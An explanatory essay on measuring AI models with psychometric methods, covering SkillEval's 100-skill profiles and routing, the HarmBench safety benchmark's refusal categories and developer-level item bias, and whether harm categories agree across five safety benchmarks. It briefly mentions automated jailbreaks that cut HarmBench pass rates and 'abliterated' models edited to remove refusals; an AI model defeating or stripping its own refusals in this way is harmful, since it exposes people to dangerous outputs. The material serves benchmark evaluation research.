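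The study lacks an obvious baseline, which would pick the three categories where earlier models did worst on average, without testing the new model at all. If that baseline reached 55% or 60%, the reduced tests at 1% would give a developer almost no information about the particular model. DiagAnchor's rise from 60% to 72% is better evidence, since only the new model's own answers can explain it. When Liu and colleagues used older models to predict the ten newest ones, DiagAnchor still beat the other methods at 10%, but by less.

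The full benchmarks are an imperfect standard too. Liu and colleagues warn that very small categories may be unstable, and the benchmarks are smaller than their item counts suggest. Belebele, a reading test, has 18,900 items, but these are the same 900 questions in 21 languages. That leaves about 26 questions for each of its 34 categories. If a model's third- and fourth-weakest categories are two points apart, another set of questions could easily reverse their order, so failing to identify the third with a reduced test would not be a real error.

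How developers divide the questions among categories also matters. With 10% of each benchmark, DiagAnchor found 65% of the weakest categories when it gave larger categories proportionally more questions, and 75% when it aimed for equal numbers in each.

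## A 100-skill profile of 3,811 models

Zhang and colleagues had only 41 models and few questions for many of their 35 mathematics skills, and they didn't show that the skill scores measured anything beyond overall ability. *SkillEval*, from October 2026, has far more data and tests directly whether they do. It profiles 3,811 language models on 100 skills, using their answers to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (reasoning and language puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (stories that take several steps of reasoning) and IFEval (instructions such as a word limit). The answers are a subset of those in *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 8,500 models. Many of the models are variants of open families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, so the results may not hold for current frontier models.

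### Cognitive diagnosis models

A cognitive diagnosis model estimates which skills a test-taker has mastered, using a Q-matrix that lists the skills each question tests. In the classic DINA version, a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it, and a question requires all of its listed skills. Test-takers who have them all answer correctly unless they slip, and everyone else has to guess. If slips happen 10% of the time and guesses succeed 25% of the time, the chance of a correct answer is 90% for those with all the skills and 25% for everyone else. In DINO, a related version, any one of the listed skills is enough. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes AI models as either having or lacking each skill.

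Experts have usually built Q-matrices by hand, and *Curriculum Brain* (2026) identifies this work as the main obstacle to using cognitive diagnosis widely. SkillEval instead uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to name two to four skills for each question. This produced 13,276 different phrases. A clustering program then merged phrases with similar meanings into 100 clusters, each of which counts as one skill.

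After merging, a question has 1.5 skills on average and a skill has about 139 questions, but 36% of the skills have fewer than ten. The prompt specified skills so narrow that fewer than 100 questions in 10,000 would share them, but merging undid much of that specificity. "Truthfulness of nested statements" covers 1,880 questions, a fifth of the total, and includes a question about cause and effect as well as puzzles about who is lying. The questions for a large skill also tend to come from a single benchmark. BBH supplies 98% of the questions on nested statements, and IFEval supplies 99% of those on word limits.

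### From mastery to a prediction

SkillEval predicts answers with a neural model that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, designed for students. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij}=\text{sigmoid}\big(f(\alpha_j\,(\theta_i-d_j)\odot q_j)\big)$$

This formula works much like the one for the 35-skill mathematics profile, but the mastery scores $\theta_i$, the difficulties $d_j$ and the question's row of the Q-matrix, $q_j$, cover 100 skills. The question's discrimination is $\alpha_j$. The operator $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the sigmoid function turns the output of the neural network $f$ into a probability.

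Suppose a question has a discrimination of 0.8 and requires two skills, each with a difficulty of 0.5. A model with mastery of 0.9 in the first skill and 0.2 in the second gets 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32 for the first and 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.24 for the second. The remaining 98 entries are zero. The network learns from the answers how much strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other, so nobody has to choose between DINA and DINO in advance.

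One BBH puzzle about people trading books requires tracking both events and objects. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. This pattern is consistent with two separate skills, but a single general ability could also produce the rise from 10% to 74%, because models that master both skills are probably better at most other things too.

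### Agreement among raters and between training runs

Three raters with engineering degrees judged whether each listed skill was necessary for its question. A majority accepted 652 of 780 question-skill pairs (83.6%), so the labels describe the questions fairly well, although the raters didn't check for missing skills. Their approval can't show that models differ on these skills separately, just as the expert committee's approval couldn't show that test takers differed separately on the seven areas of the iSkills test.

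The researchers also trained the model five times with different random starting values. For each skill, they correlated the 3,811 mastery estimates from one run with those from another, and the correlations averaged 0.96. IRTNet, a neural IRT model with up to 1,024 unnamed abilities, has no fixed order for its abilities. Its seventh ability in one run need not correspond to its seventh in the next, and its correlations were about zero. Rotating one run's abilities to match the other's as closely as possible raised them only to between 0.10 and 0.43. The Q-matrix prevents this problem by linking every estimate to a fixed set of questions.

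However, all five runs used the same answers. If a model guessed six of eight geometry questions correctly, those lucky guesses would count as mastery in every run. Agreement between the runs therefore doesn't establish reliability, which is whether a model would get a similar profile from different questions. Measuring that would require two profiles of each model, estimated from separate sets of questions.

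Johnson and Sinharay (2020), in *The Reliability of the Posterior Probability of Skill Attainment*, say that anyone who reports mastery estimates should also report how reliable those estimates are, which *SkillEval* doesn't do. Templin, in *Measuring the Reliability of Diagnostic Classification Model Examinee Estimates*, argues that cognitive diagnosis is more reliable than IRT on a test of the same length, because each skill can take only a few values, such as mastered or not. *SkillEval* can't rely on that advantage, since its mastery scores can take any value between 0 and 1.

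An experiment with 200 new models suggests roughly how many answers a profile needs. It compared profiles estimated from a random sample of each model's answers with profiles based on all 7,618 available answers. With 500 answers, the two profiles had a correlation of 0.57 for the average skill. Two separate samples of 500 would probably agree less, because here the sample was part of the full set. The same 500 answers predicted the models' scores on five benchmarks with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points using all 7,618. So 500 answers are nearly enough to predict the five benchmark scores, but far too few to estimate 100 skill scores, because they provide only about 7.5 answers per skill.

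### Removing broader abilities one level at a time

The best evidence about whether the 100 skills add anything is in an appendix, which uses partial correlations. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the idea with simulated data for one summer. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlate at 0.49, because hot days increase both. Removing the effect of temperature from both leaves a correlation of −0.02, which is the partial correlation.

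For a skill such as geometry, let $x$ be a model's estimated mastery, $y$ its accuracy on new geometry questions and $z$ its overall accuracy. The partial correlation of $x$ and $y$ is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If geometry mastery correlates at 0.70 with accuracy on new geometry questions and at 0.80 with overall accuracy, and the two accuracies correlate at 0.75, the partial correlation controlling for overall accuracy is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Most of the original 0.70 arose because strong models do well on everything. The remaining 0.25 means that models with more geometry mastery than their overall accuracy predicts also tend to do better than predicted on new geometry questions.

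*SkillEval* reports this figure for the 41 skills with at least ten questions held out of training. The average partial correlation, controlling for overall accuracy, was 0.35, so the profiles reflect more than a single general ability.

But the extra information might be about mathematics as a whole rather than geometry. About 60% of the questions come from BBH, so "overall accuracy" is mostly accuracy on BBH. A model that is better at mathematics than at BBH puzzles would do better in every mathematical skill than its overall accuracy predicts.

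The researchers tested for this by shuffling the skill labels. With ten new geometry questions and ten new algebra questions from MATH, for example, they would leave each model's geometry mastery unchanged but label a random ten of the 20 questions "geometry". If geometry mastery predicts accuracy on the random ten as well as on the real geometry questions, it only measures mathematics in general. They shuffled labels within each benchmark 20 times, and the average partial correlation was 0.22. Much of the 0.35 therefore doesn't depend on the skill labels, but some does.

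They then removed each model's accuracy on the five benchmarks separately, and finally its accuracy on the 38 subtasks into which the benchmarks were already divided:

| Accuracy removed | Partial correlation, real labels | Partial correlation, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| On each of five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| On each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

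With benchmark accuracies removed, shuffled labels predict nothing, as expected, while the real skill labels still give a correlation of 0.135. Models therefore have strengths and weaknesses within a benchmark, and the skill labels pick up some of them, but these account for less than 2% of the remaining variation.

Removing subtask accuracies leaves almost nothing in the 100 mastery scores, so they would add very little to a model's 38 subtask scores. One likely reason is that the prompt for naming skills gave GPT-4o-mini each question's benchmark and subtask, so many of the skills may be subtasks under another name. In that case, removing subtask accuracy also removes the skill. The result is evidence against the new labels, but not against separate skills, because the subtask scores may measure real differences.

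Benchmark-level differences also appear after instruction tuning. Across 81 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model's mastery of skills that came mainly from IFEval was higher by 0.126 on average. Mathematics and science skills barely changed in most model families. Instruction tuning should have this effect, but five benchmark scores would probably have shown it just as well.

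Measurement error can raise or lower a partial correlation. When Westfall and Yarkoni replaced recorded temperatures with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation between ice cream and pool deaths rose from −0.02 to 0.33. The noisy ratings removed only part of the effect of temperature, and more data would only make the leftover correlation look more certain. A noisy control should raise both the 0.35 and the figure for shuffled labels, so comparing the two is more convincing than the 0.35 alone.

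Noise in the skill scores has the opposite effect and can hide a real relationship. Some of the 41 skills have just over ten held-out questions. If only a tenth of the remaining variation in each of mastery and accuracy were real, correcting for the noise would raise 0.021 to 0.21. Skills finer than the subtasks could therefore exist but be undetectable in these data.

### Skills added to an existing test

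SkillEval adds skills to existing benchmarks, a practice called retrofitting. Coates (2026), in *Are attributes in “true” diagnostic classification modelling studies theoretically distinct*, notes that retrofitting is more common in cognitive diagnosis than building a test around the skills it measures. Critics object that retrofitted tests were often designed to measure one ability and may have too few questions for each skill. Defenders accept that the results are imperfect but think they can still give students useful feedback.

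Templin and Bradshaw (2013), who develop these models themselves, conceded in *The Use and Misuse of Psychometric Models* that a one-dimensional model fitted their data from an English exam best, which supports the objection about one-dimensional tests. They weren't surprised, because test developers usually choose questions to fit a single dimension. AI developers rarely choose them this way, so their benchmarks may contain more separate skills than school tests. The shortage of questions is a more serious problem for SkillEval, because 59 of its 100 skills had fewer than ten held-out questions and dropped out of the partial correlations.

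### Comparison with a single ability

On questions that were in the training data, a one-dimensional IRT model predicted answers better than the 100-skill profile did, with an AUC of 0.862 against 0.817. This advantage of 0.045 could come entirely from better estimates of question difficulty, rather than from using one ability instead of 100. The IRT model estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from thousands of answers to that question. SkillEval estimates both from the question's wording, so that it can make predictions about questions no model has answered yet. If a short question turns out to be very hard, the IRT estimate will reflect that, but SkillEval's may not.

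Paquin and Jain avoided this problem on MMLU by changing only the number of abilities, but *SkillEval* includes no such comparison. Its AUC on new questions was 0.722, below IRTNet's 0.754, and it reports no AUC for a one-dimensional model.

The experiment with 200 new models comes closer to measuring what individual profiles add. Before using any of their answers, the method gave every new model the same average profile, and the AUC was already 0.682. Using all 7,618 of a model's own answers raised it only to 0.693, so individual strengths and weaknesses added about 0.01. The researchers calculated this AUC separately for each model, so differences in general strength between models can't affect it. The predictions must therefore come almost entirely from some questions being harder for all models.

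### Sending questions to different models

A profile can still help choose a model for each task. A router sends each question to one of several models, to get more correct answers or to save money. *SkillEval* tested routers on 1,905 new questions with all 3,811 models to choose from. Always using the model that did best on the training questions gave 61.6% correct answers. Sending each question to the model with the highest predicted chance of success gave 65.7%, compared with 63.1% for IRTNet and 62.1% for a method that looked up the ten most similar training questions.

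How much of this gain needs 100 skill scores? A one-dimensional IRT model ranks the models the same way for every question, so its router always picks one model. That model differs from the one with the best training accuracy, and each is better on some benchmarks. The table adds a much simpler method that chooses between these two models once per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Best in training | IRT's choice | Better of the two | 100-skill router |
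|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 264 | 37.5% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| BBH | 1,159 | 71.6% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| GPQA | 246 | 37.0% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| MuSR | 136 | 52.9% | 41.9% | 52.9% | 54.4% |
| IFEval | 100 | 81.0% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| All | 1,905 | 61.6% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 65.7% |

Choosing the better of two models for each benchmark achieves about 60% of the router's gain. More than half of the gain comes from MATH, where the model with the best overall record is weak. This method has an unfair advantage because it picks the better model after seeing the test results. But it also ignores the other 3,809 models. Using training questions to choose the best of all 3,811 for each benchmark might do better still.

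*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 20 small models and 15 datasets. The leading routers performed about equally well, and all came close to a rule that uses the most accurate model on each dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of routing comes from distinguishing broad categories, such as mathematics and code. In a separate test with 13 leading models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, but several others failed to beat it.

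Finer skills may still help a little. When SkillEval raised the number of skills from 50 to 500, routing accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.6%. SkillEval didn't test a router based on the 38 subtask scores, so it is unclear whether the extra skills captured anything finer than subtasks. A skill-based router would also have a practical advantage if it could infer the skills from a user's question, since real questions come without a benchmark or subtask name.

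The router's savings are larger than its gains in accuracy. One version picks the cheapest model with a predicted chance of success above 80%. It was 99.9% as accurate as the model that had done best in training, at a quarter of the computing cost. But a router can save money just by sending easy questions to small models, which requires only an estimate of difficulty and one ability score per model. *SkillEval* doesn't compare its router with such a router.

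On 723 of the 1,905 questions, the model with the best training record was wrong and at least one model with 13 billion parameters or fewer was right. That is almost every question the larger model missed. But this isn't strong evidence for specialised skills, because with so many small models, some will be right by luck. If 100 models guess at random on a four-option question, at least one will almost certainly be correct. A router can't use these lucky successes, because a different model will be lucky next time.

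The profiles also worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The researchers retrained the method without any answers from MuSR or IFEval, then used it to route questions from both. On MuSR, it got 47.0% right, about the same as the model with the best training record (46.7%). On IFEval, it got 41.0% right, worse than picking models at random (43.7%) and far worse than using that same model for every question (73.1%). Part of the problem was that 14 of the skills in IFEval had no training questions left, but most IFEval questions involved only skills the method had already estimated from other benchmarks.

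## HarmBench and its categories of harmful request

The profiles so far describe what models can do, whereas safety benchmarks mostly test what they refuse to do. Their categories can matter a great deal, because a model that refuses to write insults but explains how to make a nerve agent is more dangerous than you would guess from its total score. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five datasets into one safety score. One of them, HarmBench, sorts its harmful requests into categories in two ways.

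In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked whether this leaderboard measures a single trait, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or prohibited requests, which they call harmful refusal. Their October 2026 audit covers 81 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Three saturated datasets

Four of the five datasets contain harmful requests, and the fifth tests for social bias. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleSafetyTests as a lower bound, with 100 short, obviously harmful requests. AnthropicRedTeam comes from people's attempts to provoke harmful replies. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process.

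Stewart and colleagues dropped SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest as saturated, since the average pass rate on each was between 92% and 94%. They kept HarmBench, where the average was 67%.

Because of this saturation, the HELM Safety total mostly reflects the HarmBench score. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 scores 0.98 on HarmBench and Grok 4 scores 0.40, but both score at least 0.92 on each of the other four datasets. Their totals are 0.98 and 0.84, and HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of that gap. Across the six models scored in that table, the correlation between the HarmBench score and the total is 0.99.

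A saturated dataset can still catch individual failures. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one for an email persuading strangers to send money. HarmBench is also close to saturated for the leading developers' models. The 21 OpenAI models in the pool passed 87% of its requests on average, and the 11 Anthropic models passed 89%.

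### Three types of request and seven kinds of harm

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 text requests and another 110 that include images. HELM Safety uses only the text requests, and 398 of them remained in the audit's analysis.

One grouping sorts requests by how they work. The 199 standard requests ask directly for something harmful. The 99 contextual requests also include background material. For example, one gives a voter's personal profile and asks for an email persuading her that an election was rigged. The 100 copyright requests ask for protected text, such as a passage from a book.

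The other grouping depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm domain | Requests |
|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 |
| Cybercrime | 67 |
| Misinformation | 65 |
| Illegal activities | 63 |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 |
| Harassment | 25 |
| General harm | 22 |

The copyright requests are the same 100 in both groupings. Most of the other domains contain both standard and contextual requests.

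Mazeika and colleagues found that, on average, attacks succeeded about equally often in each domain, though models differed substantially. The equal averages don't count against separate subscores, because Haberman's criterion does not depend on averages.

### Judges and pass marks

HELM Safety sends models the plain requests, whereas Mazeika and colleagues also used automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one kind of jailbreak to HarmBench, the scores of nine models fell by 26% on average. The audit therefore measures how models respond to plain requests, and the categories might separate differently with jailbreaks.

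Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both models gave it the best rating, so a reply that one model marked down by a single point fails, just as full instructions for a weapon would. They chose this rule because it is conservative, but a more lenient one could change the pass rates and the relationships between categories.

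The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined the prompts of five safety benchmarks with all five scoring methods and tested 13 open models. Changing the scoring method moved a model's rate of unsafe replies by a typical 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for changing the prompts. They call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small. In one extreme case, replies to the same set of prompts were 97% unsafe by one scoring method and about 12% unsafe by another.

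### One ability or several

The audit's table of 81 models and 398 requests contains about 32,000 passes and failures. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of them, fitted IRT models to the rest and predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with five different random splits. Their main measure of accuracy was log-loss:

$$\text{log-loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of hidden results and $p_i$ is the probability the prediction gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better. Always predicting a 67% chance of a pass would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical probability.

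| Abilities estimated for each AI model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten, without category labels | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one for each harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |

A structure with three abilities did better than one with a single ability in all five splits. Seven abilities did only slightly better than three, so Stewart and colleagues prefer the simpler three-ability structure. They claim that one ability is too few, but not that three is the true number.

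Some of the fits look faulty. With one ability, the simplest IRT version, which gives each request only a difficulty, had a log-loss of 0.330. A more flexible version, which also gives each request a slope, had 0.470. The published fit statistics imply that the flexible version was worse even on the results used to fit it. It should have done at least as well, because it is equivalent to the simple version when all the slopes are equal, so the software probably failed to find a good solution. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the flexible version, because the simplest version also improved, from 0.330 to 0.263, when it had three abilities instead of one.

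The improvement may come from the category labels or just from having more abilities. The labelled versions did better than the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labels help, but they also had fewer quantities to estimate and so less opportunity to fit noise. Shuffling the labels, as Hardy and colleagues did with benchmark names, would be a better check.

The models are also closely related. The pool includes Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning, and two of IBM's Granite models with and without an extra safety filter. Mazeika and colleagues found that the success of attacks varied little within model families and a lot between them. When results are hidden at random, the data used for fitting usually still includes results from a nearly identical model. Some of the extra dimensions could therefore describe families of models rather than kinds of refusal. A stricter test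 would estimate the properties of the requests without one developer's models, then predict those models' results.

Describing each model by a single ability is still a good first approximation. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a public copy of the same leaderboard results, reports an AUC of 0.924 on held-out answers for an IRT model with one ability. Most answers are predictable without categories because strong models pass most requests and weak ones pass mainly the easy ones.

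### Copyright and the other requests

The abilities for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. Copyright correlated at only 0.451 with standard requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. In the seven-domain version, most correlations between the other domains were between 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright's ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. These are correlations between estimated abilities rather than raw scores, so they are comparable to disattenuated correlations.

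Stewart and colleagues think copyright differs from the other categories because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that hasn't memorised the text can pass even if it has no tendency to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues had found that attacks seeking copyrighted text succeeded more often on the largest models, which fits this explanation. But their scoring program checked replies against the actual text, whereas HELM Safety uses language models as judges. Those judges may penalise a model that complies by inventing a passage, so memorisation may matter less in the audit's data.

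To test whether copyright requests accounted for the whole difference, Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared a single ability with separate abilities for standard and contextual requests. Two abilities did better in all five new splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability given to the actual result from about 75% to 76%. The comparison also relied on the flexible version with slopes, which had fitted the full set badly with one ability. The evidence that copyright requests differ from the rest is therefore much stronger than the evidence that standard and contextual requests need separate scores.

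### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing it. A difference between the groups' averages isn't DIF. In the audit, models available only through their developers passed 78% of HarmBench requests and models with downloadable weights passed 51%, but no request showed clear DIF, because the second group did worse in the way its lower ability predicted.

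Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11, using the Mantel-Haenszel method. It sorts models into bands of similar ability, three in this case, and compares the groups within each band. If six of eight models from one developer pass a request and one of four from the other does, their odds of passing are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, which gives an odds ratio of 9. The method combines the bands as follows:

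$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

In band $s$, $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the numbers of passes and failures for one developer's models, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are the same counts for the other developer's models, and $N_s$ is the number of models. A ratio of 1 means no DIF.

With 398 requests, some will have extreme ratios by chance. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets without any DIF and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a real request only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of the recorded ones. They flagged 13 requests when they matched models on a single overall ability, but only one when they matched them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

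A total that mixes different abilities can produce such flags by itself. For example, one developer's model might pass 80% of ordinary harmful requests and 30% of copyright requests, while a rival's passes 65% and 75%. Both would pass about 67% overall, so the method would treat them as equally able, and many copyright requests would then seem to favour the rival. Matching the models on copyright ability would remove the discrepancy.

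School tests show a similar pattern. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 items from state English and mathematics tests and found that many words associated with DIF came from minor subtopics that the tests were meant to cover. In those cases, DIF reflected a legitimate part of the subject rather than a badly written question.

Stewart and colleagues warn that the fall from 13 flags to one doesn't establish this cause. They estimated copyright ability from the same copyright requests they tested for DIF. If every model from one developer is bad at refusing copyright requests, their copyright ability will be low, and matching on it will hide a real difference between the developers.

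The fall is also less complete under a looser cutoff that treats each request separately. About 20 of the 398 requests should exceed this cutoff by chance, but 94 did with one overall ability, and 50 still did after the split into three types. One of the two judges is an OpenAI model, so some of these differences could come from how it scores replies in OpenAI's style, although the audit provides no evidence either way.

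Larger datasets suggest that differences between developers can remain even after allowing for many separate abilities. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five capability benchmarks and allowed for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability. They then rescored the models using only the items with the least remaining DIF between model families. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other changed order. Random subsets of the same length typically reversed only 11% to 25%. Zheng and Yang chose the items using models from half of the owners and rescored models from the other half, so no model influenced the choice of items it was scored on. The HarmBench comparison has only 32 models from two developers, which is too few for that design.

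### Which HarmBench subscores would have added value?

Stanford AIMS's *Reliability*, a chapter of a 2026 textbook on AI measurement, recommends reporting a subscore for each factor or revising the benchmark if one dimension isn't enough. But a better fit with more dimensions doesn't establish that the subscores have added value. That also depends on their reliabilities, which the audit doesn't report.

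The break-even formula for equally long subscores gives a first estimate of the reliability each subscore needs. Two subscores that correlate at 0.785, like those for standard and contextual requests, each need about 0.76. Seven subscores that all correlate at 0.75 each need about 0.74.

HarmBench's categories differ in length, and copyright correlates less with the others. If models' true pass rates are equally spread out in all three types of request, the audit's correlations imply that the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total is 0.86 for standard requests, 0.83 for contextual ones and 0.52 for copyright. The total's PRMSE for each subscore can't be higher than these figures, so a copyright subscore would have added value even if almost half of its variance were error.

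We can roughly estimate the actual reliabilities from the standard error of a pass rate. For the table, we assume that true pass rates have a standard deviation of 20 points in a varied pool averaging 67%, and 8 points in a pool of close rivals averaging 87%.

| Category | Requests | Reliability, varied pool | Reliability, close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 199 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Contextual | 99 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
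| Copyright | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

On these assumptions, all three types of request would easily pass Haberman's criterion in the varied pool, a much better result than most school tests achieve. Among close rivals, copyright would also pass comfortably, while contextual requests would be borderline. Harassment and general harm would probably pass in the varied pool but fail among close rivals, unless the domains are much less correlated among those rivals.

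Even when a domain with few requests passes, its subscore is an imprecise measure of any single model. A model that refuses 20 of the 22 general harm requests has a pass rate of 91%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 72% to 97%. The "general harm" category is also so vague that a developer with a low score would have to read the failed replies to know what to fix. The 56 chemical and biological requests are more useful to a regulator, who may want to see every failure whether or not the subscore helps to rank models.

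Researchers can test these assumptions because the data are public. Stanford AIMS has released the answers of all 81 models to all 400 requests, and Stanford NLP hosts HELM Safety's original output. A researcher could add up each model's passes in every category, calculate Cronbach's alpha for each subscore and apply the method that Sinharay and colleagues used for word meaning and comprehension. Repeating the calculation with one model per family, and again with only recent models, would show whether the results depend on near-duplicates or on old, weak models. Alpha would not detect any consistent bias in the two judges, so different judges or people should also score a sample of replies.

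## The same harm categories in five safety benchmarks

A reliable HarmBench subscore shows how a model handles requests like HarmBench's, as scored by HarmBench's judges. But readers usually want to know whether a model that does well on "privacy" or "fraud" in one safety benchmark will also do well on the category of the same name in another.

The definitions give some reason to doubt that the categories match across benchmarks. *BELLS-O*, a 2026 benchmark of safety filters, defines privacy harms as doxxing (publishing someone's private details), surveillance, disclosing personal data and stalking. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) adds data theft and making deepfakes. According to *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, limits the category to replies that contain sensitive, nonpublic personal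 information. A reply that explains how to track a partner's phone would therefore count under the first two definitions, but not under Llama Guard's. *BELLS-O* also puts fraud under "harmful manipulation", while the second list puts it under "economic harm".

### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined the prompts of five safety benchmarks with all five scoring methods. They also checked whether categories with the same name rank models in the same order. All five benchmarks take their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so these categories should be easier to compare than most.

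Each of 13 open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same replies. A difference between scorers therefore can't come from a model answering differently the second time. The scorers have very different standards:

| Benchmark | Judge model | What the scorer looks for | Average on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Any ethical concern | 0.57 |
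| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | How far the reply complies against policy, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 0.20 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | Failure to refuse, specificity and convincingness, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any kind of answer | 0.97 |

The last scorer marks nearly everything as unsafe, so it barely distinguishes between models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons that depend on differences between models, but kept its prompts.

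### Campbell and Fiske's test

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Here the traits are harm categories and the methods are benchmarks. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Fraud, benchmark A | Privacy, benchmark A | Fraud, benchmark B |
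|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, benchmark A | 0.70 | | |
| Fraud, benchmark B | 0.80 | 0.50 | |
| Privacy, benchmark B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The correlation between two measures of the same category, called the convergent correlation, is 0.80 for fraud and 0.30 for privacy. The correlation between different categories within one benchmark, called the discriminant correlation, is 0.70 in both benchmarks. Fraud passes the test because 0.80 is higher than 0.70. Privacy fails because 0.30 is lower, which means that a model's privacy score on benchmark A predicts its fraud score on A better than it predicts its privacy score on B.

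Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated both averages for ten categories, using rank correlations:

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
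| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Four categories pass narrowly, and three fail by a wide margin. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks rank models more consistently on concrete harms, such as fraud, because it is easier to agree on what counts as an unsafe reply.

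Measures often fail this test, and Campbell and Fiske thought failure was probably typical of psychological measures. They also proposed an easier test, in which the convergent correlation only has to exceed the correlations between different categories on different benchmarks. In the invented table, those are the two 0.50s. Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't report correlations of this kind.

That gap matters most for the categories that pass. The pool includes three "abliterated" models, edited to remove their tendency to refuse. Two of them were among the four least safe models in every condition, while Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. Such extremes raise every correlation, just as mixing old and new models does on a capability leaderboard. Fraud scores on two benchmarks might correlate at 0.84 because some models refuse almost everything and others almost nothing. If fraud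 scores on one benchmark also correlated at 0.84 with adult content scores on another, labeling the scores by category would add no information.

### What 13 models can show

With 13 models, a single rank correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.95. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks narrows this interval somewhat, but every pair uses the same models. Nine of the 13 are abliterated or fine-tuned versions of other models, so the pool is less varied than 13 unrelated models would be. Differences of 0.03 or less are therefore far too small to interpret, and seven of the ten categories are effectively ties.

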